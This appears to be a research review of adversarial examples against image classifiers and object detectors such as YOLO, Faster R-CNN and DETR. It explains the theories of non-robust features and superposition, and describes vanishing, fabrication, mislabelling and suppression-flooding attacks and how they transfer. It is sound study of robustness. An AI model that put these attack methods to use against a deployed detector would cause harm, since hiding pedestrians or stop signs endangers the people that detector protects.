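
### Useful patterns that people ignore

The linear account explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why a network relies on patterns that people ignore, or why separately trained networks often share a weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that those patterns are real evidence about the label. Training rewards accuracy, so a faint texture that reliably accompanies cats is as useful to a classifier as ears.

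They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

useful: average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: average over pictures of the smallest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

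A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. Suppose one measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Another averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Used alone, the first classifies about 84% of animals correctly and the second about 98%, so ordinary training favours the second. An attacker who can move each measurement by 0.02 can shift a typical cat's second measurement to that of a typical dog, while barely changing the first.

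To show that real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations could teach a model the right classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a wrong class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always the next class on the list.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the classifier output the chosen class.
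4. Store the perturbed picture with the chosen class as its label. To a person, a picture of a dog now simply has the wrong label, "cat".
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new classifier did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. It would have learned nothing about real cats if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to upset one network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got similar results. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test pictures.

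| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is more convincing, despite its lower numbers. With random classes, a perturbation towards "cat" may make a picture look very slightly more like a cat, so the visible content can give a little evidence for the label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. With a fixed rule, the visible content points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned from shapes would call every real dog by the next name on the list and score close to zero, so any success has to come from the perturbations.

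Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the data. They used an adversarially trained network, which had learned to rely less on those features. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced the same activations as the training picture in the network's last hidden layer. A new classifier trained on the adjusted pictures had some resistance to attack, even without adversarial training.

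That resistance is limited. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the new classifier's accuracy fell from 42.2% at 3/255 to 2.0% at 8/255, while the network with adversarial training kept 61.6% accuracy at 8/255.

### What this predicts about transfer

If two networks learn from similar pictures, they will probably learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that alters those features should mislead both. To test a consequence of this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set perturbed by the fixed rule, using perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. This is consistent with the explanation, but the evidence comes from only five architectures.

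Preetum Nakkiran posed a direct challenge by making perturbations designed to fool one network without transferring to others. The attack raises the target network's score for the wrong class while keeping a group of similarly trained networks on the right one. This should be very difficult if every perturbation worked through shared features, but Crawford and colleagues used the same method and fooled the target network on 98.1% of pictures. A classifier trained on such perturbations learned almost nothing, and its accuracy on normal pictures was 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% with the fixed rule. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist and never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause.

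To find out how common such cases are in ordinary attacks, which aren't designed to produce them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. For every successful adversarial image, they measured how far it moved the copies' average output, compared with the typical distance between clean pictures of the same two classes. A value near 1 means the copies treat the altered picture as a different kind of thing. The researchers call images with values near 0 "adversarial bugs", quirks of one particular set of weights.

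Against an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful adversarial images with a value below 0.10 was:

| Budget | Share below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Attacks with very small perturbation budgets mostly exploit quirks of one network, while attacks at 8/255 and above almost always change something that copies of that network also rely on.

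Because this measure is itself a form of transfer, it can't independently prove that shared features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial images at 16/255 kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images deliberately made not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original label. This gives some support to the shared-features explanation, because a real feature of cats should survive a small rotation, whereas a quirk of the weights may not.

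The two kinds of weakness also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. At a perturbation of 1/255, SAM cut the share of images below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The perturbation needed to alter shared features averaged about 3/255 with or without SAM, but adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

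The copies in this study had the same architecture and training as the target. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, plain ten-step attacks nearly always fooled the surrogate but usually failed on other models. Copies of one network can evidently share features that a different architecture does not use in the same way.

Another objection is that non-robust features may not be real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone, and concludes that they are not as useful. The accuracy on unaltered pictures still stands, but it supports a narrower claim, because a pattern can help to separate ten classes and still be a poor basis for other tasks.

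### Fine detail

Another explanation concerns the frequencies at which useful patterns occur. Any picture is a sum of waves. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies make up detail from one pixel to the next. People recognise objects mainly from low and middle frequencies, while a network can use the whole range.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues filtered ImageNet pictures until only fine detail (high frequencies) remained and the content was nearly invisible to people. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still classified more than 50% correctly, choosing among a thousand classes. An attacker can change such detail with little visible effect on the picture.

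On this account, perturbations should transfer between models that use the same frequencies, and fail against a model that blurs or shrinks its input before processing it. The main evidence against it is that effective perturbations don't have to be high-frequency. When Sharma and colleagues restricted attacks to chosen frequencies, the attacks improved only if low frequencies were included, and the same was true when the attacks were transferred to other models. ImageNet models with adversarial training were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset and differ markedly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. People have trouble seeing high-frequency perturbations, but this doesn't explain why adversarial images exist.

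### Many features in the same units

Researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. Those who study networks' internal workings often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, so a picture with more fur moves the activations further along the "fur" direction. (Ilyas and colleagues instead use "feature" to mean a function of the picture.) A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and many networks need more. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers.

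A network can store the extra features along directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the value that the network reads for feature j is:

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i

The sum is normally small, because most features are absent from any one picture. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. If an attacker activates each of them by 0.05, in the direction that raises the reading for "cat", that reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, though nothing in the picture looks like a cat.

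Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks for which they could calculate the best perturbation in advance. The input contains evidence for several classes, the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network passes the input through a layer with fewer units than classes. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions average 0. When the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change large enough to switch the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

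If this account is right, attacks should transfer between two networks to the extent that the networks arrange their features in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement by changing which classes occurred together in the training data. When classes occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When co-occurrence linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. On this account, models trained on similar photographs share weaknesses because the photographs push them towards similar arrangements.

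The evidence from image models is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained small vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output, and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack from one class to another would disturb the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit network also classified poorly, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of effective dimensions used, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, but do not conclude that it is necessary.

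Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units, they found that more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

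Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. It rebuilt the activations of robust models more accurately, which they read as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD images activated 351 of these features in the last stage, compared with 126 for clean images, as the superposition account predicts. FGSM images activated only 128. Both findings are indirect, and they acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition accounts for.

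Gorton and Lewis also interpret Ilyas and colleagues' experiment differently. They think a classifier can learn about real cats from mislabelled, perturbed pictures because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right and merely interfere with "cat". Both explanations fit the accuracy figures, but they differ in whether they attribute a feature's fragility to the data or to how a network stores the feature.

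Crawford and colleagues conclude from their work on the cleaned-up training set that the features a network uses depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset. At 8/255, most successful attacks on the classifier trained on that set altered features that its copies shared, rather than exploiting quirks of its weights. Although non-robust features had been removed from the pictures, the classifier had built new ones from what was left.

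## How detectors such as YOLO are misled

An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, while an object detector scores thousands of possible boxes, several of which usually cover each object. An attacker who wants to hide a dog therefore has to suppress every box that could mark it. PGD still works, but its loss must cover all those boxes. The attacker can also choose which kind of error to cause.

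### From picture to boxes

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of fast detectors that process the whole picture in a single pass. Much of the attack research uses an old member of the family, YOLOv3 from 2018. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe how it works, in steps that come down to these:

1. The backbone, a convolutional network, turns the picture into grids of features at three resolutions. For a picture of 416 × 416 pixels, the grids have 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells.
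2. Each cell outputs three candidate boxes, which it adjusts from preset shapes called anchors. That makes 10,647 candidates per picture.
3. Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class.
4. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the highest class probability and discards every candidate below a confidence threshold. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "dog" probability of 0.95 has a confidence of 0.86.
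5. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the other boxes of that class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next box that is left.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, suppression deletes the box with the lower confidence score.

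### Why one wrong score is not enough

Suppose five overlapping candidates mark the same dog, and the threshold is 0.3, the value McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020) used with YOLOv3 in *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*. The table shows each candidate's confidence under three made-up attacks. The first affects only the best candidate. The second lowers every candidate's log-odds by 2.5, and the third lowers them by 3.5.

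| Candidate | No attack | Best box only | All boxes, by 2.5 | All boxes, by 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Output for the dog | A | B | A | none |

Without an attack, suppression keeps A and deletes the rest. If the attacker lowers only A's confidence below 0.3, no stronger box overlaps B, so B survives and the detector still reports the dog with almost the same confidence. The detector misses the dog only when all five candidates are below 0.3.

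Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the weaker attack on all boxes would have been enough to hide the dog. Raising the threshold makes objects easier to hide but false objects harder to create.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found that a tiny change to a single picture was enough to hide a stop sign from Faster R-CNN, a leading detector of the time. At each step of the attack, they lowered the highest "stop sign" score among all the boxes. When they confined the change to the sign itself, the detector labelled the sign a vase. They had reasons to expect such attacks to fail, because a detector has to find its own boxes, can't place them very accurately, and often resizes features, all of which could disrupt a delicate pattern.

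Hiding faces in their tests was a little easier than it looks, because they had raised the face detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 to stop it from marking too many faces.

### Detectors built in other ways

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network picks out areas that may contain an object, and a second network labels each area as a class or as "background" and adjusts its box. An attacker can target either stage. If the first stage proposes no area around a dog, the second stage cannot classify it.

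DETR (Detection Transformer) has no suppression step. Its backbone turns the picture into a grid of tokens, an encoder mixes information between the tokens, and a decoder uses a fixed set of learned vectors called queries. Each query outputs either one box with a class or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one query and the remaining queries to "no object", so the network learns to avoid duplicate boxes.

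Recent YOLO versions have moved in the same direction. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) traces the change from YOLOv5 onwards. YOLOv8 (2023) dropped anchors and has no separate objectness score, so its class scores alone indicate whether an object is present. YOLOv10 introduced a training method that makes non-maximum suppression unnecessary.

YOLO26 came out on January 14, 2026. Vina's *Why Ultralytics YOLO26 removes NMS and how that changes deployment* presents the removal of non-maximum suppression as the model's main advance. However, according to Ultralytics, the company that develops it, YOLO26 has two output heads and runs the one that needs suppression unless the user selects the other, because the first is more accurate. Ultralytics reports 40.9 to 57.5 mAP with suppression, depending on model size, and 40.1 to 56.9 without, a difference of less than one point.

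| Detector | Score that marks an object | Handling of duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Objectness × class probability | Suppression |
| Faster R-CNN | Proposal score, then class score against "background" | Suppression |
| YOLOv8 | Class score | Suppression |
| YOLO26 | Class score | Suppression by default, optional head without it |
| DETR | Class score against "no object" | One query per object, learned in training |

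### Turning the training loss against the detector

Cihang Xie and colleagues set the pattern with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack they introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017). Against Faster R-CNN, the attacker picks a wrong label for each proposed region that the detector classifies correctly, then lowers this sum:

Σ (score of the true label − score of the wrong label), over all regions still classified correctly

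DAG drops a region from the sum as soon as its label flips, then continues with the rest. Xie and colleagues also made the detector's first stage keep more overlapping regions than usual, so that the attack would cover near-duplicates that could otherwise replace the fooled regions. DAG is slow. Nguyen and colleagues' survey of published attacks on detectors cites tests in which it took 50 to 100 rounds and at least a minute per picture.

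Chow and colleagues' attack, Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), is faster and covers more goals. It starts from the loss that trained the detector. For YOLOv3 the loss has four parts:

L = L_obj + λ₁ · L_noobj + λ₂ · L_loc + L_class

L_obj is low when the boxes assigned to real objects have high objectness, and L_noobj is low when all other boxes have low objectness. L_loc measures errors in position and size, L_class measures errors in the label, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. During training, the loss compares the detector's output with a list of the objects in the picture. The attacker replaces that list with a false one, O*, and runs PGD on the pixels to lower a loss chosen for the attack. The list and the loss together determine the kind of error:

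| Goal | False list O* | Loss to lower |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Empty | L |
| Fabrication | The detector's original output | −L |
| Mislabelling | The original boxes with wrong labels | L |

The vanishing attack shows how one loss can deal with thousands of candidates. With an empty list, no box belongs to an object, so L_obj, L_loc and L_class are all zero. What remains, apart from the constant λ₁, is:

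−Σ ln(1 − Cᵢ), over all candidates i

Cᵢ is the objectness of candidate i, and the slope of each term with respect to that candidate's log-odds is also Cᵢ. A box with objectness 0.92 therefore influences the search about 18 times as much as one at 0.05. As the strongest boxes weaken, the search shifts to whichever boxes now score highest, so the attacker doesn't need to know which candidate non-maximum suppression would have kept.

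Fabrication reverses the sign and raises L. Raising L_noobj increases the objectness of thousands of empty boxes until many exceed the threshold. But raising all of L also damages the real boxes, so this version of fabrication is close to an untargeted attack, which raises the training loss by any means. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, uses only the objectness loss for both vanishing and fabrication.

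An attacker can also edit the list for a single object. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) does this with TOG, either deleting the target's box and label or keeping the box and changing the label. Since the other objects stay on the list, the loss also penalizes changes to their detections. A picture with one undetected pedestrian looks far more normal to the operator than a picture with no detections.

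The same method also works on detectors without an objectness score. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes YOLOv8's training loss as having one term for class scores and two for the shape and edges of the boxes. With an empty list of objects, only the class term remains, and lowering it reduces the score of every class in every candidate box. Against a two-stage detector, the attacker can lower the proposal scores or raise the "background" score. Other attacks shrink or move the boxes without changing the labels.

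### Flooding the suppression step

Suppression compares boxes in pairs, so its running time depends on how many boxes reach it and how much they overlap. If the best of 100 boxes overlaps all the others, suppression deletes the other 99 after 99 comparisons. If none of the boxes overlap, it deletes nothing and has to compare every pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

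An attacker who wants to overload this step needs many confident boxes that overlap little. Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks that produce such boxes. Daedalus raises the confidence of the boxes, shrinks them and reduces the IoU of each pair, so that suppression does not remove them and the output fills with false objects. It needs more than 600 iterations per image, too many for live video.

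Phantom Sponges, which Avishag Shapira, Alon Zolfi and colleagues published in 2023, aims to delay detection. It computes one universal perturbation in advance, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one for each frame. Its loss also favors perturbations that keep the real objects detected, so the operator may see correct boxes that arrive too late. Nguyen and colleagues note that traffic monitoring needs at least ten frames per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for all processing of each frame.

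How much delay an attacker can cause depends on the software. Some programs cap the number of boxes that enter suppression, which also caps the delay. DETR always outputs the same number of boxes and has no suppression step to overload. The same should be true of YOLO26 when the user selects its suppression-free head, but with the default head it still has the kind of suppression step these attacks exploit.

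### Results on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN

Nguyen and colleagues compared attacks using the same 5,000 validation images from COCO, a standard dataset with 80 object classes, and the same budget of 10/255. The table gives the mAP after one and after ten steps of TOG, where 100 is a perfect score.

| Attack | YOLOv3, 1 step | YOLOv3, 10 steps | Faster R-CNN, 1 step | Faster R-CNN, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
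| None | 52.8 | 52.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Untargeted | 45.0 | 21.7 | 48.3 | 25.8 |
| Vanishing | 39.9 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 40.2 |
| Fabrication | 45.6 | 38.3 | 51.4 | 45.0 |

The untargeted attack cuts each detector's score by more than half. It took less than a second per picture on YOLOv3 and less than four seconds on Faster R-CNN. The paper reports a 60.22% drop for YOLOv3, but its own scores give 58.9%. Its figure of 14.77% for fabrication on Faster R-CNN is also wrong, since the score fell from 58.1 to 45.0, a drop of 22.5%.

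Earlier work that Nguyen and colleagues cite found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage detectors. These results only weakly support this finding under the strongest attack, where the two-stage Faster R-CNN loses 55.6% of its score and the one-stage YOLOv3 loses 58.9%. The gap is wider for the vanishing attack, where Faster R-CNN loses 30.8% and YOLOv3 loses 39.2%.

The vanishing attack does the most damage after one step, but the untargeted attack does much more after ten. This is probably because the vanishing loss levels off once the objectness scores are low, while the untargeted loss can keep rising as the detector produces wrong labels, misplaced boxes and false objects.

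Chow and colleagues' own results are far more severe. At a smaller budget, 8/255, and also with ten steps, they report these scores for YOLOv3 on COCO:

| Attack | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 54.89 |
| Vanishing | 0.51 |
| Fabrication | 5.89 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 7.02 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 0.90 |
| Universal vanishing perturbation | 12.73 |

The two sets of results conflict. The vanishing attack leaves YOLOv3 with 0.51 mAP in Chow and colleagues' study but 32.1 in Nguyen and colleagues', even though the second study used a larger budget, which can't make the best possible attack weaker. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their results may differ from the originals because they rewrote TOG for different software and ran it on different trained weights. Since a weak attack is poor evidence of a model's resistance, Chow and colleagues' scores are the better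 guide to how vulnerable YOLOv3 is, provided that the two studies measured mAP in comparable ways. It is unclear whether they did, because mAP depends on which low-confidence boxes the evaluation counts.

The universal perturbation is weaker than one made for a specific picture, as with classifiers, but faster to apply. For one version of YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues needed eight hours to compute it but only about a millisecond to add it to a picture, compared with 0.37 seconds for a tailored vanishing attack.

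### Why mAP can hide a successful attack

To score one class, evaluation software sorts the predicted boxes for that class from highest to lowest confidence and marks a box as correct if it overlaps a real object enough, for example with an IoU of at least 0.5. At each position in the list, it computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). The average precision for the class is the precision averaged over the levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of this score over all classes. The calculation uses the confidence values only to order the boxes.

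Suppose a vanishing attack lowers the confidence of every correct "dog" box from 0.9 to 0.2, while the false ones stay at 0.1. The correct boxes still rank above the false ones, so the average precision doesn't change, but a system with a threshold of 0.3 now finds no dogs. Evaluation software commonly counts boxes down to a confidence of 0.05 or less, far below the threshold of a working system, so it can miss this effect. This may account for part of the gap between vanishing and untargeted attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' table, and part of the conflict with Chow and colleagues' results.

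Fabrication attacks can also leave average precision unchanged. For example, a detector might correctly find both objects of a class, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, while an attack adds 100 false boxes. If the false boxes have a confidence of 0.7, they rank below both correct boxes and average precision stays at 100%. If they have a confidence of 0.95, they rank above both and average precision falls to about 2%. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, the operator sees 102 boxes in both cases.

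Mean average precision (mAP) averages over classes, so it understates the effect of an attack with a single target. If an attacker hides every person in COCO, and the average precision for "person" falls from 60 to 0, mAP over the 80 classes falls by only 0.75 points. Removing one particular pedestrian from one picture barely changes mAP. A latency attack that preserves the real boxes may not change it at all.

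Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks don't aim to reduce mAP. A vanishing attack is better measured by the share of objects missed at the threshold the system uses, a fabrication attack by the number of false boxes per image, and a latency attack by the processing time per frame.

### Transformer detectors and current YOLO versions

DETR at first looked resistant to attack. In a separate white-box comparison on 500 pictures, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven detectors against EBAD, an attack designed to transfer between detectors. DETR lost only 8% of its mAP, the smallest drop, while a small version of YOLOv3 lost 43%. The researchers suggested that newer detectors may be more robust.

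In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) introduced AFOG, an attack designed for transformers. It learns where in the image a perturbation does the most harm and concentrates it there. They tested it on twelve transformer detectors.

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, aim at a step inside the network instead of its output. In DETR's encoder, each token collects information from the others as a weighted average, and the weights are called attention. A token on a dog's ear might give large weights to other parts of the dog. The attack runs as follows:

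1. Run the detector on the clean picture and find the tokens that lie inside its boxes.
2. Record the raw attention scores of those tokens in the encoder's last layer.
3. Choose a corrupted version of the scores. In the simplest one, called dispersion, all scores are equal, so the token averages over the whole picture.
4. Use PGD to change the pixels until the real scores come close to the corrupted ones.

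The loss has no term for boxes or classes. The table gives the mAP on COCO at 8/255 with ten steps. This mAP is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, a stricter measure than the one Nguyen and colleagues appear to use, so the scores are not comparable with theirs. DINO is a successor to DETR in which each token attends to only a few learned positions, and the word after "DINO" names the backbone.

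| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Attention attack (dispersion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

DETR loses about 98% of its score, at a smaller perturbation budget than the one at which EBAD lowered it by 8%. The different IoU thresholds can't explain a gap of that size. Jayasundara and colleagues also list EBAD at about 10/255, where it leaves DETR with 34.9 mAP. EBAD is therefore a weak attack on this model, and its results don't show that DETR resists white-box attacks.

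The advantage over AFOG is large for DETR but small or absent for some of the other models. The paper's headline score for DINO with Swin-L, 1.44, comes from a different corruption, which reverses the order of the attention scores. The researchers took AFOG's scores from Yahn and colleagues' paper instead of running the attack again.

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four ways of corrupting DETR's attention. Each left the detector with less than 3 mAP, while random noise of the same size left 39.9, so an attacker can do great damage by targeting attention, whichever corruption they choose. They conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself, but their results don't show this. The perturbation passes through the backbone first and can change the attention only by changing the backbone's features, which also carry the picture's content. AFOG, whose loss is based on the detections,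 also leaves DETR with only 4.1 mAP.

There appear to be few white-box results for faint pixel noise on current YOLO versions. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* applies FGSM and PGD to YOLOv8, a 2023 model since followed by YOLO11 and YOLO26. An attacker with the weights should still be able to mislead the newer models, because their class scores still respond to pixel changes and the training loss still supplies a gradient. It is unclear how far their accuracy would fall with noise limited to 8/255, or what effect YOLO26's suppression-free head would have, since it gives each object fewer strong candidates for an attacker to defeat.

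The next generation of YOLO may also be open to attacks on attention. In the YOLO27 preview that Sapkota and Karkee describe, the two larger models use queries and a transformer decoder, and the largest also has self-attention in its backbone. Ultralytics has not yet released these models, and their published accuracy figures are preliminary.

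## Whether an attack carries over to other detectors and to cameras

The severe drops in mAP reported so far come from attackers who have the detector's weights and feed it the altered file directly. An attacker without the weights usually has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, and one who wants to fool a camera can change only the scene in front of it. Either restriction makes a faint perturbation much less effective.

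### From one detector to another

Nguyen and colleagues measured transfer with EBAD, which adds up the losses of one or more surrogates and uses a victim detector's outputs to guide the search. They used each of the seven detectors from their white-box comparison as both surrogate and victim, giving 49 pairs, and tested them on the same 500 pictures with a limit of 10/255. The table shows the percentage of its mAP that each victim lost. The last column comes from a separate test of random noise with the same limit on all 5,000 validation pictures, so it is only roughly comparable with the other columns.

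| Victim | Attack computed on the victim itself | Average over the six other surrogates | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| DETR | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| FCOS | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| GLIP | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Averaged over the seven victim models, a transferred perturbation reduces mAP by 7.1% and random noise reduces it by 4.3%, so noise alone would account for about 60% of the apparent transfer. The largest reduction for any pair is 19.1%, when a perturbation made on Faster R-CNN is applied to RetinaNet.

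Resistance to one kind of attack is also a poor guide to resistance to the other. The MobileNet version of YOLOv3 is the easiest detector to fool when the attacker has its weights and the hardest when the attacker doesn't.

Using several surrogates together works better. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to compute three sets of images, each time with RetinaNet as the victim guiding the search, and tested them on many other detectors. (They report 26 unseen detectors in the text but list 23 in the results, including some that had served as surrogates.) None of the detectors below was a surrogate. GLIP and Grounding DINO were trained partly on captioned pictures and can look for objects named in a text. RTMDet is a fast one-stage detector from 2022.

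| Victim | Random noise | Faster R-CNN + YOLOv3 | The same two + FCOS + SSD | YOLOv3 + GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra R-CNN | 5.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

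For scale, EBAD with two surrogates cost those surrogates themselves only 22.6% (Faster R-CNN) and 19.7% (YOLOv3).

With four surrogates, DETR loses as much as the older convolutional detectors. It looked resistant in the pairs because EBAD works poorly with DETR as a surrogate. Perturbations computed on RetinaNet cause slightly larger losses in DETR (8.8%) than those computed on DETR itself (8.0%). RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO were more resistant, and Nguyen and colleagues report losses below 10% for all three. This holds for the first pair of surrogates, but with four surrogates the smaller versions of RTMDet and GLIP lose 10 to 14%.

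### Why some detectors resist

A shared backbone sometimes seems to help an attack carry over, but only a little. Four of the seven detectors in the pairs use ResNet-50. When one of these is the victim, it loses 9.9% on average to attacks from surrogates with the same backbone and 7.9% to attacks from the others. Most of that gap comes from one pair, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which have more in common than the backbone. With DETR, a shared backbone doesn't help. In the ensemble test with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, FCOS lost less with the ResNet-50 backbone that it shared with a surrogate (11.8%) than with ResNet-101 (14.7%).

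The effect of training data is harder to judge. All these detectors were trained on COCO, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the newer ones may be more resistant because of extra data, new architectures or different training, but they don't separate the three. Versions B and C of GLIP allow a crude check because they share a design and C was trained on more data. With four surrogates, B loses 11.3% and C loses 10.2%, so the extra data made little difference in this case.

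Better evidence comes from deepfake detection, a related problem. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measures transfer between 60 models that tell fake pictures from real ones, using 3,540 ordered pairs per attack. Attacks transferred better between models that shared a backbone or training data. The factor that mattered most was an identical backbone for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another. These models don't output boxes, so the result may not apply to object detectors. If it does, it would explain why nobody has found a single rule for when attacks transfer.

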